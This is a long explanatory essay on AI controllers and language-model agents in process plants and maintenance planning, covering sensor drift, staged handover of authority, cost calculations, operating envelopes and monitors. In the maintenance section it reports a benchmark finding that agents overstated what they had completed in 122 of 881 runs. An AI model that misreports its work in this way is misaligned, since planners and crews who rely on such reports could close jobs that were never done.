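In 2016 Google's machine-learning system advised the staff who ran the cooling in its data centres, and in 2018 the company let the system control the cooling directly. Data-centre cooling uses pumps, chillers and fans, much as a process plant does, but it makes no product that can go off-specification. In 2022 Yokogawa, a Japanese maker of control systems, ran an AI controller at a chemical plant in Japan for 35 days. The run was long enough to show that such a controller can keep a real process steady around the clock, but short for finding rare faults. A fault that occurs about once a year has only a one-in-eleven chance of appearing in 35 days.

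Yokogawa has since worked with Aramco, the Saudi oil company, at the Fadhili gas plant, where several reinforcement-learning agents control the unit that removes acid gases. In such a unit, a solution of amines absorbs hydrogen sulphide and carbon dioxide from the raw gas, and steam drives them out so that the solution can be reused. Too little amine or steam leaves acid gas in the product, and too much wastes energy, so the agents make the same kind of trade-off as the optimiser on the column.

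Engineer Live's *AI agency* describes a three-phase deployment by Yokogawa. The company first built a detailed simulator of the unit, trained the agents in it and tested how they behaved near the limits and under a wide range of disturbances. It then introduced them one subsection at a time. Finally, it connected them to the plant's existing control system and left the safety and interlock functions unchanged. In preliminary results, amine and steam consumption fell by 10–15% and power use by about 5%.

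Those are the companies' own figures, and Engineer Live gives neither a baseline nor a measurement period. Both matter because, as the article notes, changes in feed composition and heat make this unit hard to control. Comparing the months before and after could attribute to the agents an improvement caused by the weather. Operators also report far fewer manual interventions, which is a good sign if the agents left them little to correct, but interventions would also fall if operators had stopped checking.

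Engineer Live also says that Yokogawa's algorithm finds its strategies "without predefined models" and can adapt to situations outside its training. The first claim is true only in the sense that the algorithm doesn't need equations for the process. It was trained on a simulator, which is itself a model, and any error in the simulator can end up in the policy. The second claim is harder to establish, since nobody can test a controller on every situation its designers left out.

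Honeywell's Experion Cognition makes recommendations and automated decisions, and its agents are meant to detect abnormal situations and deal with them on the operator's behalf. In June, Honeywell announced a live proof of concept for the petrochemical company Borouge International in Ruwais, Abu Dhabi, as reported in Hydrocarbon Processing's *Honeywell introduces Experion Cognition to deliver autonomous control room operations* (2026). Dealing with abnormal situations is more ambitious than trimming steam use during normal operation, because the process is outside its usual operating conditions.

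The chief executive of Honeywell's process automation business says the product "brings autonomous control rooms into production". Borouge's stated plans are more modest. It will do further work to demonstrate the technology's potential and will assess whether to extend it to its other facilities. The announcement describes a significant gain in efficiency only as a "potential", but it is more definite about staffing. Honeywell expects each operator to take on more, and less experienced people to run plants as veterans do. Less experienced staff are the least able to notice that an agent has misread the situation, and relying on them goes against Adelard's advice that operators should be able to do the task themselves.

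More such products are planned. Chemical Processing's *Schneider Electric, NVIDIA and HPE Develop Industrial AI Agents* reports that the three companies announced agents in October 2026 that will "recommend or initiate corrective actions" while personnel keep control of critical decisions. How much control personnel keep will depend on who defines which decisions are critical.

### Agents built on language models

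Much of the newer research on abnormal situations uses agents built on large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. *From Detection to Action* (2026) argues for using them. Reinforcement-learning agents can optimise complex tasks such as running a reactor, but fundamental challenges have limited their adoption in process plants. A language-model agent could coordinate equipment monitoring, reason about plant-specific documents, and use other software to test a recovery plan before anyone carries it out. The paper leaves open whether such an agent would be fast enough, because a plant mixes continuous processes with discrete events and a late recovery plan is useless.

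In one experiment in *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems* (2026), a group of these agents adjusted the parameters of a simulated process with no physical hardware attached. The simulator gave them snapshots of its state as structured text, and they formed hypotheses, changed a parameter and looked at the next snapshot. They managed the task, which the paper calls a proof of concept. Snapshots suit questions about the present state, but a slow trend is harder to find in them unless the designers include enough history.

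*OperAItor* (2026) tested ways to check an AI agent's actions before they reach the plant. Its simulated process turns isopropanol into about four tonnes of acetone an hour, with eight control loops, 22 alarms, five pairs of duty and standby pumps, and 11 independent safety functions. The researchers ran four language models through 20 scenarios, each with one or more faults, under five arrangements. These were no check, a second language model as judge, a simulation, fixed rules on which actions are allowed, and the same kind of rules with a projection of the actions' consequences.

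With Llama 3.2 3B, a small model, there were 13 stops without any check, 7 with the fixed rules and 15 with the language-model judge. The difference between 13 and 15 is too small to show that the judge made things worse, but there is no sign that it helped. The drop to 7 is more persuasive, and another advantage of fixed rules is that an operator can read them. Larger models may need the rules less, and the result comes from a simulator, so it is better evidence for the design than for the exact numbers.

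### The timber kiln at RISE

Limits on an agent's actions don't help when the agent fails to detect a fault. In November 2026 Elektroniktidningen, a Swedish electronics magazine, reported on a trial at the research institute RISE in which AI agents looked after a simulated timber kiln at a sawmill. The agents monitored the drying, diagnosed faults and could request actions within preset limits. A humidity sensor gradually began to give wrong values. None of the AI models identified the fault, no alarm went off, and the simulated timber was damaged.

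Kilns have little tolerance for this kind of error. RISE, which offers sawmills a kiln simulator called DrySim, says that a small change in the drying parameters can greatly affect the result. For example, if the sensor reads too high, the controls vent moist air that the wood still needs, so its surface dries too fast and cracks.

Joakim Eriksson of RISE, who built the simulator for the trial, concluded that an agent's usefulness depends on what its tools let it see, and its danger on what they let it do. He and his colleagues are working on ways to add context to industrial data, such as what a sensor measures, where it sits, its unit and which values are reasonable. For example, 50°C is normal in a timber kiln but alarming in a cooling system. The work is part of a project called OTTO, which Vinnova, Sweden's innovation agency, is funding with 11.82 million kronor until April 2029.

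Such context would prevent some mistakes, but a drifting sensor can be wrong for weeks while still giving plausible values for a kiln. Knowing the sensor's location helps more, because the agent can then compare its readings with those of any nearby sensors.

The trial shows that current agents can miss a fault of this kind. It isn't enough to estimate how often they would, because Elektroniktidningen doesn't name the models or give the number of runs. It also mentions no human operators who faced the same drift, so it is unclear whether people would have noticed. Agents with a second humidity reading or a record of the timber's weight might have done better.

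### How a drifting sensor misleads everyone at once

An operator supervising an AI often relies on the same sensor as the AI, so the operator is not an independent check when that sensor drifts. Take the column again, now running at 148°C with 0.9% impurity. Its thermometer starts to read high, by another half a degree each month. The basic controller responds by cutting the steam until the reading returns to the 148°C setpoint. After three months, the reading is still 148°C, but the real temperature is 146.5°C and impurity has risen to more than 1.1%, beyond what the customer accepts.

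The operator sees a flat line exactly on its setpoint, as they would under good control. The AI receives the same reading of 148, and the temperature alarm doesn't sound because it uses the same signal. The column uses 0.6 tonnes less steam an hour, worth 18 euros, and the monthly report may well list this as a success for the AI.

Model-predictive control can further hide slow sensor drift. To stop small model errors from building up, the controller compares each prediction with the actual reading and shifts its next forecast by the difference. It handles drift the same way, so its forecasts gradually adjust to match the faulty readings. A reinforcement-learning policy trained only on perfect simulated sensors has had no opportunity to learn to discount faulty readings.

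*An LLM-Assisted Multi-Agent Control Framework for Roll-to-Roll Manufacturing Systems* (2025), about machines that process flexible material from one roll to another, proposes a monitoring agent that does consider sensor drift. It works in two layers. The first measures how far the current performance P(t) lies from its baseline and reacts when

‖P(t) − P_baseline‖ > 2σ_baseline

where σ_baseline is the normal variation. The second layer then weighs possible causes, among them worn bearings, changes in the material and drifting sensors, and gives each a confidence score. The paper credits language models with round-the-clock vigilance without fatigue.

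A weakness of the two-layer design is that the search for a cause begins only after the performance figures in P have changed. If P contains only the column's temperature, the controller keeps it at its baseline and the second layer never starts. If P also contains steam flow, the agent may detect the drop in performance, provided it stands out from normal variation. The choice of what to include in P may therefore matter more than how capable the agent is.

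Purely statistical methods can help too. Livina, Willett and Bell (2025), in *Tipping point analysis helps identify sensor phenomena in humidity data*, analysed records from humidity instruments using a technique that finds changes of behaviour in a series of measurements. Such methods need no language model, but someone must still decide whether the sensor or the process has changed.

The surest remedy is a measurement that doesn't depend on the suspect sensor. For the column, this could be a laboratory sample, a second thermometer or a heat balance that shows too little steam for the stated temperature. For the kiln, it could be the weight of a few boards, measured by hand. Applied Physics, a vendor of precision instruments, explains that most industrial humidity probes sense moisture through a thin polymer film. Fumes and solvents can settle on the film and shift the reading, and the company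 says drift is inevitable because the film has to stay exposed to the air. It recommends routine calibration according to risk, which is sound advice even though one would expect it from a vendor.

The optimiser's margin gives a rough idea of how often to calibrate the sensor. Its limit is 0.1 percentage points inside the customer's, which is equivalent to two-thirds of a degree. At half a degree a month, the drift uses that up in about forty days. Before the AI, the operators may have run the column at 150°C, where the same drift would have taken more than five months to spoil the product. An optimiser saves money by running closer to the limits, which makes the plant more sensitive to bad sensors, so some of the savings should go into checking them.

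### From simulator to direct control

At Fadhili, Yokogawa started with a simulator and then moved to one subsection after another, a pattern that engineers also recommend elsewhere. In ETN's *Tekoäly ei saa vielä päättää teollisuusverkoissa* ("AI may not yet decide in industrial networks"), Timo Lindfors of the IT company Advania discusses AI that manages plants' computer networks. He expects plant owners to begin with tasks where they can contain any damage, and to loosen the limits as the AI works successfully. He knows of no Finnish plant network where AI makes changes without human approval.

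"As things work" is a loose test for giving a system more authority. A plant owner can ask for something more definite at each stage:

| Stage | What the AI may do | Evidence for going further |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator | Control a simulated plant | The simulator reproduces plant records that nobody used to build it, and the AI keeps within limits through disturbances and sensor faults |
| Silent running | Calculate from live data, with no effect on the plant | Its predictions match later measurements across different feeds, seasons and shifts |
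| Advisory mode | Recommend changes | Accepted changes have the predicted effect, and engineers have explained the rejected ones |
| Limited closed-loop mode | Write a few setpoints within narrow bands | Savings hold up against comparable periods without the AI, purity included, and operators have taken over successfully in practice |
| Wider closed-loop mode | Write more setpoints or use wider bands | The same again for each extension |

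If an AI stays within limits in all of 300 varied simulator runs, a plant owner can be 95% confident that its true failure rate is below about 1%, but only for situations like those simulated. The tests should therefore include faults such as a drifting humidity sensor, a stuck valve and a delayed laboratory result. RISE's trial is a good template. The owner could also run it with an operator at the screen, to find out whether the operator and the AI together catch problems that the AI misses alone.

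During silent running, the AI's recommendations never reach the plant, so engineers can check how well it predicts the effects of the operators' moves, but not the effects of the moves it would have made itself.

In advisory mode, the record tends to make the AI look better than it is, because operators reject its worst recommendations. Suppose they accept 960 of 1,000 recommendations without trouble and reject 40, of which 15 would have spoiled the product. A report of 960 good changes would be accurate, but it would leave out the 15 harmful changes the system would have made in closed-loop mode. The rejected recommendations are therefore the most useful evidence about direct control. Someone should run each of them through the simulator before the plant owner stops requiring operators' approval.

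Once the AI controls a few setpoints, engineers can test its savings fairly by switching between it and the old method every few days in random order, for long enough to cover different feeds and weather. The plant loses some of the savings during the test, which may be why companies prefer to compare results from before and after the AI was introduced. The bands within which the AI can move the setpoints should start narrow enough that a wrong value anywhere inside them does little harm, and the monitors and fallback should work independently of the AI.

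Lindfors would also require the AI to present a plan for undoing each change before making it. He notes that in many critical settings, even a human expert needs a second expert to check their work. Undoing a network change mostly means restoring a file, but the plan for a column also has to cover where the off-specification product will go.

A new crude oil, a rebuilt heat exchanger or a retrained model makes part of the evidence for direct control obsolete, so the system should return to advisory mode until engineers have checked it under the new conditions. Plants are likely to skip this step because the savings from direct control will already be in their budgets.

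## Maintenance planning, from a failure prediction to a scheduled job

Maintenance can't really run in a closed loop, because software can't do physical work such as opening a pump. An AI system can do most of the work leading up to the repair, from reading the sensors to writing the work order and proposing a date, but a planner still has to schedule the job and a crew has to carry it out.

### From a vibration reading to a work order

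Suppose a pump feeds the refinery column (its figures, like the column's, are invented). A sensor on the bearing housing measures vibration, and others measure speed, flow and temperature. The first step is anomaly detection, in which software estimates how much the pump should vibrate at its current speed and flow, and raises an alert if the reading stays well above that, for example at 4.5 millimetres a second when the estimate is 2.8. The planner may have information that the software lacks. If a technician remounted the sensor on Monday and the readings jumped that day, the mounting is the first thing to check.

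Diagnosis then looks for the cause, and the frequency of the vibration helps. An unbalanced rotor shakes the pump once per revolution, so at 25 revolutions a second it produces a peak at 25 hertz. A pit in the outer ring of a ball bearing makes a small knock each time a ball rolls over it. In a simple bearing, the frequency of the knocks is

f = (n/2) × s × (1 − d/D)

where n is the number of balls, s the shaft speed in revolutions per second, d the diameter of a ball and D the diameter of the circle that the balls' centres follow. With eight balls and d/D of 0.2, f is 80 hertz, so a growing peak there points to the outer ring. An AI system can search for such patterns in thousands of machines overnight. The planner adds the pump's history. If its last two bearings failed because the pipework was pulling the shaft out of line, a third bearing will fail too unless somebody fixes the pipes.

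Some of that history is in old work orders, which crews write in a hurry and in their own shorthand. *An LLM-Agentic Framework for Intelligent Work Order Management in Industrial Maintenance* (2026) counts labelling work orders to reflect the maintenance required and linking alerts to specific sensors among the hard tasks. The rest is in people's memories. *Organizational Practices and Socio-Technical Design of Human-Centered AI* (2026) includes a case that examines how service technicians and data analysts work together on outliers that AI already detects. An analyst can tell that a reading is unusual but may need a technician to judge whether it matters.

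Next, the model estimates the remaining useful life or the probability of failure by a certain date. The planner needs the probability, because the estimated remaining life alone doesn't show whether a job is urgent or can wait. Suppose that estimate is 60 days and the next shutdown is in 30. If the model's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 29 days, the pump has a 15% chance of failing before the shutdown. If the standard deviation is 10 days, the chance is about 0.1%, even though the estimate is still 60 days.

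The software then drafts a job with a task, a parts list, the hours needed and a deadline. According to TechTarget, industrial AI agents currently do more coordination than control, checking what needs attention, which part it takes and which technician is free. An agent is more useful if it checks the stock of bearings before recommending a repair. The planner may know things the software doesn't, such as that the only fitter who has worked on this type of pump is on leave until the 14th.

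Fitting the job into the schedule is another constrained problem. In a simple form, the software chooses a week t_j for each job j so as to minimise

Σ_j [c_j(t_j) + p_j(t_j) × K_j]

Here c_j(t_j) is the cost of doing job j in week t_j, p_j(t_j) is the chance that the machine fails before then, and K_j is the extra cost if it does. The jobs scheduled for a week may not require more hours than the crews have, and no job may start before its parts arrive. Software can compare far more schedules than a person can. The planner supplies facts that change the costs. For example, a cancelled order may leave the column at half rate in the second week, so stopping the pump then would cost little.

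Once the job is approved, the crew isolates the pump, drains it and opens it. They record what they find in the work order, and that record should then go back to the model. An entry like "Bearing replaced, OK" is almost useless as feedback, whereas "Outer ring pitted, inner ring clean" at least confirms the diagnosis.

### When the pump should wait

Take the 15% chance of failure before the shutdown in 30 days. An overhaul now costs 10,000 euros. At the shutdown it costs 6,000, because the column is standing still anyway. A failure costs 80,000, most of it lost production. If the planner waits, the expected cost is

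0.15 × 80,000 + 0.85 × 6,000 = 17,100 euros

so he should overhaul the pump now and save 7,100 euros on average. The break-even probability is

p* = (C_now − C_shutdown) / (C_failure − C_shutdown) = 4,000 / 74,000 = 5.4%

Above 5.4% the overhaul should go ahead, and below it the pump should wait.

But the planner knows of a standby pump that the equipment database lists under another unit. With the standby running, a failure would cost 20,000 euros, which reverses the decision.

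| | No standby pump | Standby pump |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of a failure | €80,000 | €20,000 |
| Overhaul now | €10,000 | €10,000 |
| Wait for the shutdown (expected cost) | €17,100 | €8,100 |
| Break-even probability | 5.4% | 28.6% |
| Cheaper choice at 15% | Overhaul now | Wait |

The planner changed the outcome by correcting a cost. The 15% prediction is sound and is the same in both columns.

He can be wrong too. If nobody has started the standby pump for a year, it may not start when the crew needs it. If the chance of that is one in five, the average cost of a failure rises to 32,000 euros and waiting costs 9,900 euros, almost the same as an overhaul now. A half-hour test start would be worthwhile.

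A third option is to inspect the pump first. If an inspection could show for certain whether the pump would last until the shutdown, the expected cost would fall to 6,600 euros, because the planner would pay for an early overhaul only in the 15% of cases that need it. Such an inspection would be worth up to 3,400 euros without a standby pump and up to 1,500 euros with one. Real inspections are worth less because their results are less certain.

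Xie, Abdin and Fang (2025), in *Toward Decision-Oriented Prognostics*, ask whether a more accurate prediction leads to a better maintenance decision. For this pump, it often wouldn't. If a better model put the chance of failure at 12% instead of 15%, the choice in both columns of the table would stay the same. Without a standby, confusing a 4% chance of failure with a 7% chance would matter a lot, because the break-even point lies between them. A plant owner with money for either a better model or an accurate register of standby equipment might do well to start with the register.

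### Postponed jobs

A planner can be right to postpone each of twelve jobs and still end up with a bad plan. Suppose twelve pumps without standbys each have a 5% chance of failing before the shutdown, which is below the break-even point, so each job should wait. If the failures are independent, the chance that at least one pump fails is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%. This may still be the cheapest plan, but the production manager would probably want to know about that risk.

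The postponed jobs also compete for crew time at the shutdown. If each of the 12 overhauls takes two crew-days, they need 24 crew-days, but two crews have only 20 in a ten-day shutdown. Two pumps therefore go back into service without an overhaul, and the 6,000 euros in the calculation never applied to them. The planner may also have counted on one standby to cover two pumps.

A system that presents one proposal at a time doesn't show the planner which jobs he has already postponed. He needs a list of them that shows how long each has waited, the latest probability of failure and the crew time the job will take at the shutdown. The software should recalculate the probabilities every week or so, because a 5% estimate from a month ago doesn't account for how much a bearing has worn since.

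### More time to check

It should be easier for a person to check an AI's work in maintenance planning than in the control room. The planner has days to decide, and can order a second vibration reading, send an oil sample to the laboratory or ask the operator whether the pump sounds different. These checks can provide evidence that the model did not have. The planner can also cancel the work order until the crew starts. Adelard also suggests that AI output may be more feasible to verify in maintenance than in live operation.

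The planner may not use the time available. On a site with 2,000 monitored machines, if 2% produce a proposal each week, he gets 40 a week. If he goes through them in a one-hour meeting, each gets 90 seconds, though the deadlines are weeks away. A distant deadline can make things worse, because he doesn't have to look at the proposal on any particular day. The draft arrives with every field filled in, which makes it look finished and encourages automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated output without enough checking.

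Approving the job is also safer for him personally. If he postpones it and the pump fails, everyone will know he had a warning, whereas nobody can prove that an unnecessary overhaul was unnecessary.

The planner can use the two break-even points to choose which proposals to review closely. For a pump with these costs, a 3% chance of failure justifies waiting and a 60% chance justifies an overhaul, whether or not the pump has a standby. Between 5.4% and 28.6%, the decision depends on whether it has one, which the planner can find out. If the software marked the proposals that a fact like this could reverse, he might be able to study eight properly instead of skimming 40. This is another form of the deferral rule, since it directs his attention to where a review is most likely to change the decision. He should still check a few of the others in case the predicted probability is wrong.

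### What a repair does to the evidence

Failures are rare in a well-run plant. If each pump fails once in eight years on average, a group of 40 similar pumps gives the model five failures a year to learn from, and those may have different causes. Public datasets don't help much. Patel, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *AssetOpsBench*, reviewed a catalogue of 135 public industrial datasets and found only one with any work-order or operational context. Only 53 mentioned failure modes, typically one or two each.

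Acting on a failure prediction destroys much of the evidence about whether it was right. If a model predicts that a pump will fail within 30 days because of a worn bearing, a crew may replace the bearing and find that the pump keeps running. The repair may have prevented a failure, or the old bearing might have lasted another year. Inspecting the old bearing can confirm the diagnosis, but not that the pump would have failed within 30 days.

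This can mislead a model as well as a planner. Suppose 100 pumps trigger a warning, each with a true 15% chance of failing if left alone, and the planner overhauls 90 of them in time. One or two of the remaining ten fail. The database now contains 100 warnings and one or two failures, which looks like a risk of about 1.5% because the overhauls prevented most of the failures. If engineers retrain the model on those records without correcting for the overhauls, it will estimate a risk of about 1.5% for the next pump with the same warning. That is well below the 5.4% break-even point, so the system will recommend waiting.

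The standard statistical way to avoid this mistake is to treat the life of a repaired bearing as censored, meaning that it lasted at least until the repair but nobody knows how much longer it would have lasted. That stops the model from counting 90 overhauls as 90 false alarms, but it doesn't reveal when those bearings would have failed. The ten pumps that kept running are also a biased sample if the planner chose them because they seemed the healthiest.

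A plant can test the model's predictions on pumps with reliable standbys, where waiting is often cheaper anyway, by letting them run under closer monitoring and recording what happens. If 20 such pumps each have a 15% chance of failing, as predicted, about three should fail. The chance of no failures is 4%, so that result would be a fair sign that the model overestimates the risk. Nobody should run this experiment on equipment whose failure could hurt someone, and the results from well-protected pumps may not apply to others.

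### Technicians with failure alerts

The most detailed field evidence on people who use such predictions comes from truck maintenance. Harris and Yellen (2024), in *Decision-Making with Machine Prediction*, studied a large American company's private fleet, where technicians decide each week which engines to repair. In March 2020 the company bought an AI tool that issues an alert when a component is at high risk of failing. The tool uses only sensor readings and fault codes that the technicians could already see, but a truck produces about 4,000 readings and ten fault codes on a typical day, and each technician looks after 30 to 60 trucks.

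Using data on about 700 trucks, the researchers compared the six months before the tool was introduced with a twenty-month period that began a year after its introduction. Technicians took the alerts into account but did not follow them automatically. A high-severity alert raised the chance of a repair that week by 18 percentage points, against an ordinary weekly rate of 10.5%, but only 36.6% of these alerts coincided with a repair in the same week. In some of the other cases, technicians may have sensibly decided to wait, and in others, nobody may have noticed the alert.

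Overall, neither repairs nor breakdowns changed significantly, but a rise in repair costs between the two periods, which straddled the start of the pandemic, could have hidden the tool's effect. Harris and Yellen therefore modelled the technicians' decisions to separate the effect of the tool from that of higher costs. In that model, the technicians' ability to tell a truck that would break down from one that wouldn't rose from 0.60 to 0.70, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The estimated saving was 240 to 480 dollars per truck per year, or 85% of the most that better repair decisions could have saved.

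The saving came from fewer unnecessary repairs, with no reduction in breakdowns. Management had bought the tool to warn technicians about bad engines, but it proved most useful for reassuring them that an engine was sound. For a planner with a crowded shutdown ahead, reliable advice that a job can wait could be as useful as a warning.

These results need some caution because the company did not assign the tool at random, and the saving is a model's estimate of what would have happened at constant repair costs. The method also assumes that technicians know little that isn't in the data. That is plausible for a truck with hundreds of sensors, but much less so for a plant where the planner's knowledge of one standby pump reverses the decision. Harris (2025) still listed the study as a working paper that July.

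The trucking figures also show how even a good tool produces false alarms. High-severity alerts preceded 21.4% of breakdowns and occurred in only 2.3% of truck-weeks without a breakdown. But only about 1.7% of truck-weeks had a breakdown, so a thousand truck-weeks would include about four alerts followed by a breakdown and 23 that were not. Some of those 23 alerts probably led to repairs that prevented a breakdown, but the records can't show how many.

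A technician who receives four correct alerts and 23 false ones may stop paying attention to them. *Predictive maintenance for industry 5.0* (2022) notes that earlier research repeatedly found decision-makers rejecting system-generated maintenance advice. According to Adelard, experienced users can lose confidence in a system if it makes early mistakes on tasks they find simple. Users also sometimes keep trusting a system after its accuracy has declined.

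In maintenance, the right policy can produce many apparent false alarms. When the planner overhauls pumps at a 15% risk of failure, 85 out of 100 would have lasted until the shutdown. Crews will therefore open up many pumps that look serviceable, and if nobody has told them to expect this, they will reasonably conclude that the model is bad.

Comparable figures for planners in refineries and chemical works are hard to find. Golightly, Kefalidou and Sharples (2017) observed in *A cross-sector analysis of human and organisational factors* that much of the research on predictive maintenance had looked at the sensing and analysis technology. A study that randomly gave some planners the AI's advice and withheld it from others, then followed the equipment for several years, would tell us more about the effect of that advice than another improvement in prediction accuracy would.

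### Language-model agents on maintenance tasks

Agents built on language models could take over more of the planner's preparation, because they can read work orders and manuals and retrieve sensor data. To test such agents, Patel and colleagues, mostly at IBM, worked with reliability engineers for 18 months to write 141 tasks about chillers and air-handling units in data centres. The agents had access to 2.3 million sensor readings and 4,200 work orders spanning 11 years.

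In one task, an agent is asked to forecast a chiller's energy use for the coming week. The chiller was off for the preceding days, so its recorded power is zero. The agent should explain that there isn't enough data for a forecast, and it fails if it produces a plausible number instead.

The best model in the main comparison, GPT-4.1, completed 65% of the tasks. Its score fell to 38% when the agents had to draw up a full plan before carrying it out. Two smaller models did well on sensor and diagnosis tasks, but one solved only 2 of the 36 tasks involving work orders and the other only 7. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so their scores are a poor guide to what current models can do. Another language model marked the tasks, which is a further weakness, although the researchers checked its judgements against those of four experts on a sample of 40 tasks.

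The kinds of error are more informative than the totals. An automated analysis of 881 runs found 122 cases in which an agent overstated what it had completed. In a maintenance database, that could mean a work order is closed for an inspection that never happened, so the crew's own record should determine when a job is closed. Agents also often failed to ask for clarification. When specialist agents could ask the coordinating agent questions, one model's score rose from 59% to 66%. Letting agents ask the planner questions, such as whether a pump has a standby, might raise scores further, but the benchmark did not test that.

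*Knowledge Graphs as the Missing Data Layer for LLM-Based Industrial Asset Operations* (2026) attributes some of the failures on this benchmark to asking language models to count records and join tables, which ordinary database software does reliably. In *PHMForge*, Li (2026) tested agents that can call established algorithms for predicting failures. An agent with those tools got all five remaining-useful-life tasks right on each of three attempts, but managed this on only one of the five when given just text describing equivalent evidence. Five tasks are too few for a firm estimate, but the difference is in the expected direction and suggests that the language model should choose the calculation and leave the arithmetic to other software. Li also found that the leading models were better at calling tools than at planning when to call them.

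These tests measure whether an agent can complete a task on its own, not whether a planner makes better decisions with the agent than without it. The missing standby pump shows how different the two can be.

### Approve each job, or stop the wrong ones?

Adelard classes predictive maintenance as advice, so a person must actively accept each proposal. In *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, Sharma and Pursiainen (2026) set out four ways to oversee AI in critical infrastructure. They allow the machine more freedom than Adelard does, placing predictive maintenance in the "human-on-the-loop" group, which needs no approval for each job. They reserve full automation for tasks such as balancing an electricity grid within milliseconds. Both works argue from general principles, and neither compares the two arrangements in a working maintenance department.

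The disagreement is therefore about what happens if the planner does nothing. The pump job goes ahead in Sharma and Pursiainen's version but not in Adelard's.

If a job is cheap and easy to undo, it seems better to let the system schedule it and the planner cancel it than to require approval first. Suppose the AI requests 200 extra vibration readings a month, each taken by a technician with a hand-held instrument at a cost of 40 euros. At two minutes per approval, the planner would spend nearly seven hours a month on the requests and would probably stop reading them after the first week. The system could instead add the readings to the technicians' rounds, up to a monthly limit, and the planner could cancel any he dislikes. The limit matters because cheap jobs also take up crew time. Some cheap jobs don't qualify because mistakes in them aren't easy to undo, such as adding the wrong oil when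 topping up a gearbox.

The two positions are close on safety-critical equipment. Sharma and Pursiainen require a human to approve high-consequence decisions, where errors could cause major harm, before they are carried out. They also expect one installation to use several forms of oversight at once. The nuclear industry has been cautious in practice too. Muhlheim, Ramuhalli and colleagues (2023) reported in *Status Report on Regulatory Criteria Applicable to the Use of Artificial Intelligence* that any use of AI at nuclear plants was then focused on applications unrelated to safety.

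But approval alone doesn't protect such equipment. An emergency shut-off valve that hasn't moved for eleven months produces hardly any data, and a fault may stay hidden until somebody needs the valve. The most dangerous thing an AI could do is judge the valve healthy and propose nothing, because the planner would then have nothing to review. Crews should therefore keep testing the valve at fixed intervals, whatever the model predicts. The AI can suggest an earlier test but should have no power to postpone one.

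The 10,000-euro overhaul lies between these cases, and the label "predictive maintenance" is too broad to determine how it should be handled. The system could reserve a bearing from the store and provisionally book a crew without asking, since the planner can release both with a click. Opening the pump should wait for his approval, because the overhaul is expensive, stops production and can introduce new faults. Before approving it, he should have to confirm whether there is a standby pump and when someone last started it.

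## Operating limits and the return of control to people

A pump stays as it was while a planner puts off a decision about it, but an AI in closed-loop mode keeps changing setpoints while the operator thinks. Engineers therefore have to set rules beforehand for when the AI must stop and what happens next, and these rules are the "conditions" in conditional automation.

### Writing the limits down

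The operating envelope is the range of conditions and outputs within which the AI may act. For the distillation column, it might allow closed-loop mode only while the feed is between 80 and 110 tonnes an hour, the crude is one of four types that engineers have tested, two thermometers agree to within a degree, and no crew has an open work permit on the unit. It would also limit what the AI does, for example to bottom temperatures between 147°C and 152°C and moves of half a degree every quarter of an hour. (These figures are invented, like the earlier ones.)

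Adelard distinguishes this envelope from two other regions. The safe region, which comes from the hazard analysis, covers the conditions in which the system remains safe. The effective region covers the conditions in which the supplier has shown, through specifications and tests, that the AI works well. The envelope should lie inside both. At 144°C the column is safe but its product is spoiled, so the AI isn't effective there. An AI can also be effective outside the safe region, for example if it makes excellent product at a pressure so close to the relief valve's setting that a small disturbance would open the valve.

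The effective region is the harder one to map. Adelard warns that an AI may still fail at odd points inside it, so good results at 90 and 100 tonnes of feed don't guarantee a good result at 95.

The safe limit on one variable can also depend on another. A feed of 110 tonnes may be fine in winter but too much for the condenser when the cooling water is warm. The envelope could allow 110 tonnes with cooling water up to 20°C and subtract 2 tonnes for each degree above that, which gives 94 tonnes at 28°C. With a separate fixed limit on each variable, engineers would have to either permit high feed with warm cooling water or ban high feed all year.

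The plant's control system should enforce the envelope from outside the AI, so that a faulty model can't loosen its own limits. It clips any out-of-range setpoint and disconnects the AI when a required condition is no longer met. The limit for reconnecting should be stricter than the limit for disconnecting. If the AI disconnected at 110 tonnes and reconnected at 109.9, a slightly unsteady feed would switch control back and forth repeatedly.

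Bye (2026) calls this approach confinement in *AI and Operational Boundaries*. His example is a machine-learning agent that controlled the level of a tank in the chemical industry, where a conventional controller was unsuitable. Engineers can test such an agent for its intended use because its inputs and outputs are limited. If it fails, back-up safety systems handle the consequences. An AI that reads two hundred measurements and writes twelve setpoints is much harder to confine.

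Tight limits cost money. If the AI saves 24 euros an hour and the column runs 8,000 hours a year, an envelope that covers 60% of those hours saves 115,200 euros, and one that covers 90% saves 172,800. If a day of spoiled product costs 40,000 euros, the wider envelope loses its financial advantage once it causes more than about 1.4 extra bad days a year. Adelard describes the same trade-off more generally, noting that tighter limits make an AI easier to monitor, but that much of its value lies in coping with conditions nobody tested. A tight envelope also produces more handovers, each of which carries a risk.

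Sometimes it is better to change an AI's surroundings than its operating limits. Adelard suggests installing extra lighting for an AI that analyses images. A refinery could use a blending tank, so that the composition of the feed changes slowly and stays within the tested range.

### Three kinds of monitor

Automated monitors can track the AI's environment, its internal health or its behaviour. An environment monitor checks the AI's inputs and surrounding conditions, such as feed composition and weather, and triggers when any of these leaves its permitted range. Checking each reading separately misses unusual combinations. For example, if feed and steam always rose and fell together in the training data, high feed with low steam may be new to the AI even though both readings are within range.

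Engineers can add a detector that measures how far the current combination of operating conditions is from those on record. But the detector learns what is normal from the same records as the AI. If a flow meter read 5% low while those records were collected, the detector will treat the wrong readings as normal and may raise an alert when a technician repairs the meter. If the records contain only three days of hard frost, the detector has little basis for judging a fourth.

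Adelard notes that all these methods assume the training data have the same distribution as the data in operation, and that some of them make the AI's predictions less accurate. It would prefer developers to make the AI more robust to unfamiliar data, and it wants the hazard analysis to examine what happens when the AI makes errors on such data.

A health monitor reads the AI's internal state. It might trigger when the confidence score falls below a threshold, or when five versions of a model give conflicting outputs for the same readings. Leyli-abadi and colleagues describe a power-grid design of this kind, which gives an early alert when confidence is low. The confidence score is a weak check because it comes from the same component that is being checked. A simpler health check is a heartbeat, a signal that the AI's software must send every few seconds. It reliably catches a program that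 has crashed, but not one that is still running and producing wrong outputs, because that program continues to send the signal normally.

A behaviour monitor checks the AI's outputs and triggers when a setpoint, or the speed of a change, goes outside fixed bounds. This is probably the most dependable kind of monitor because the bounds don't depend on the AI, but it misses errors within them, such as a setpoint moved half a degree in the wrong direction. Adelard thinks it unlikely that anyone could identify every incorrect output of a complex AI, so it may be necessary to confine the AI to an envelope known to be safe.

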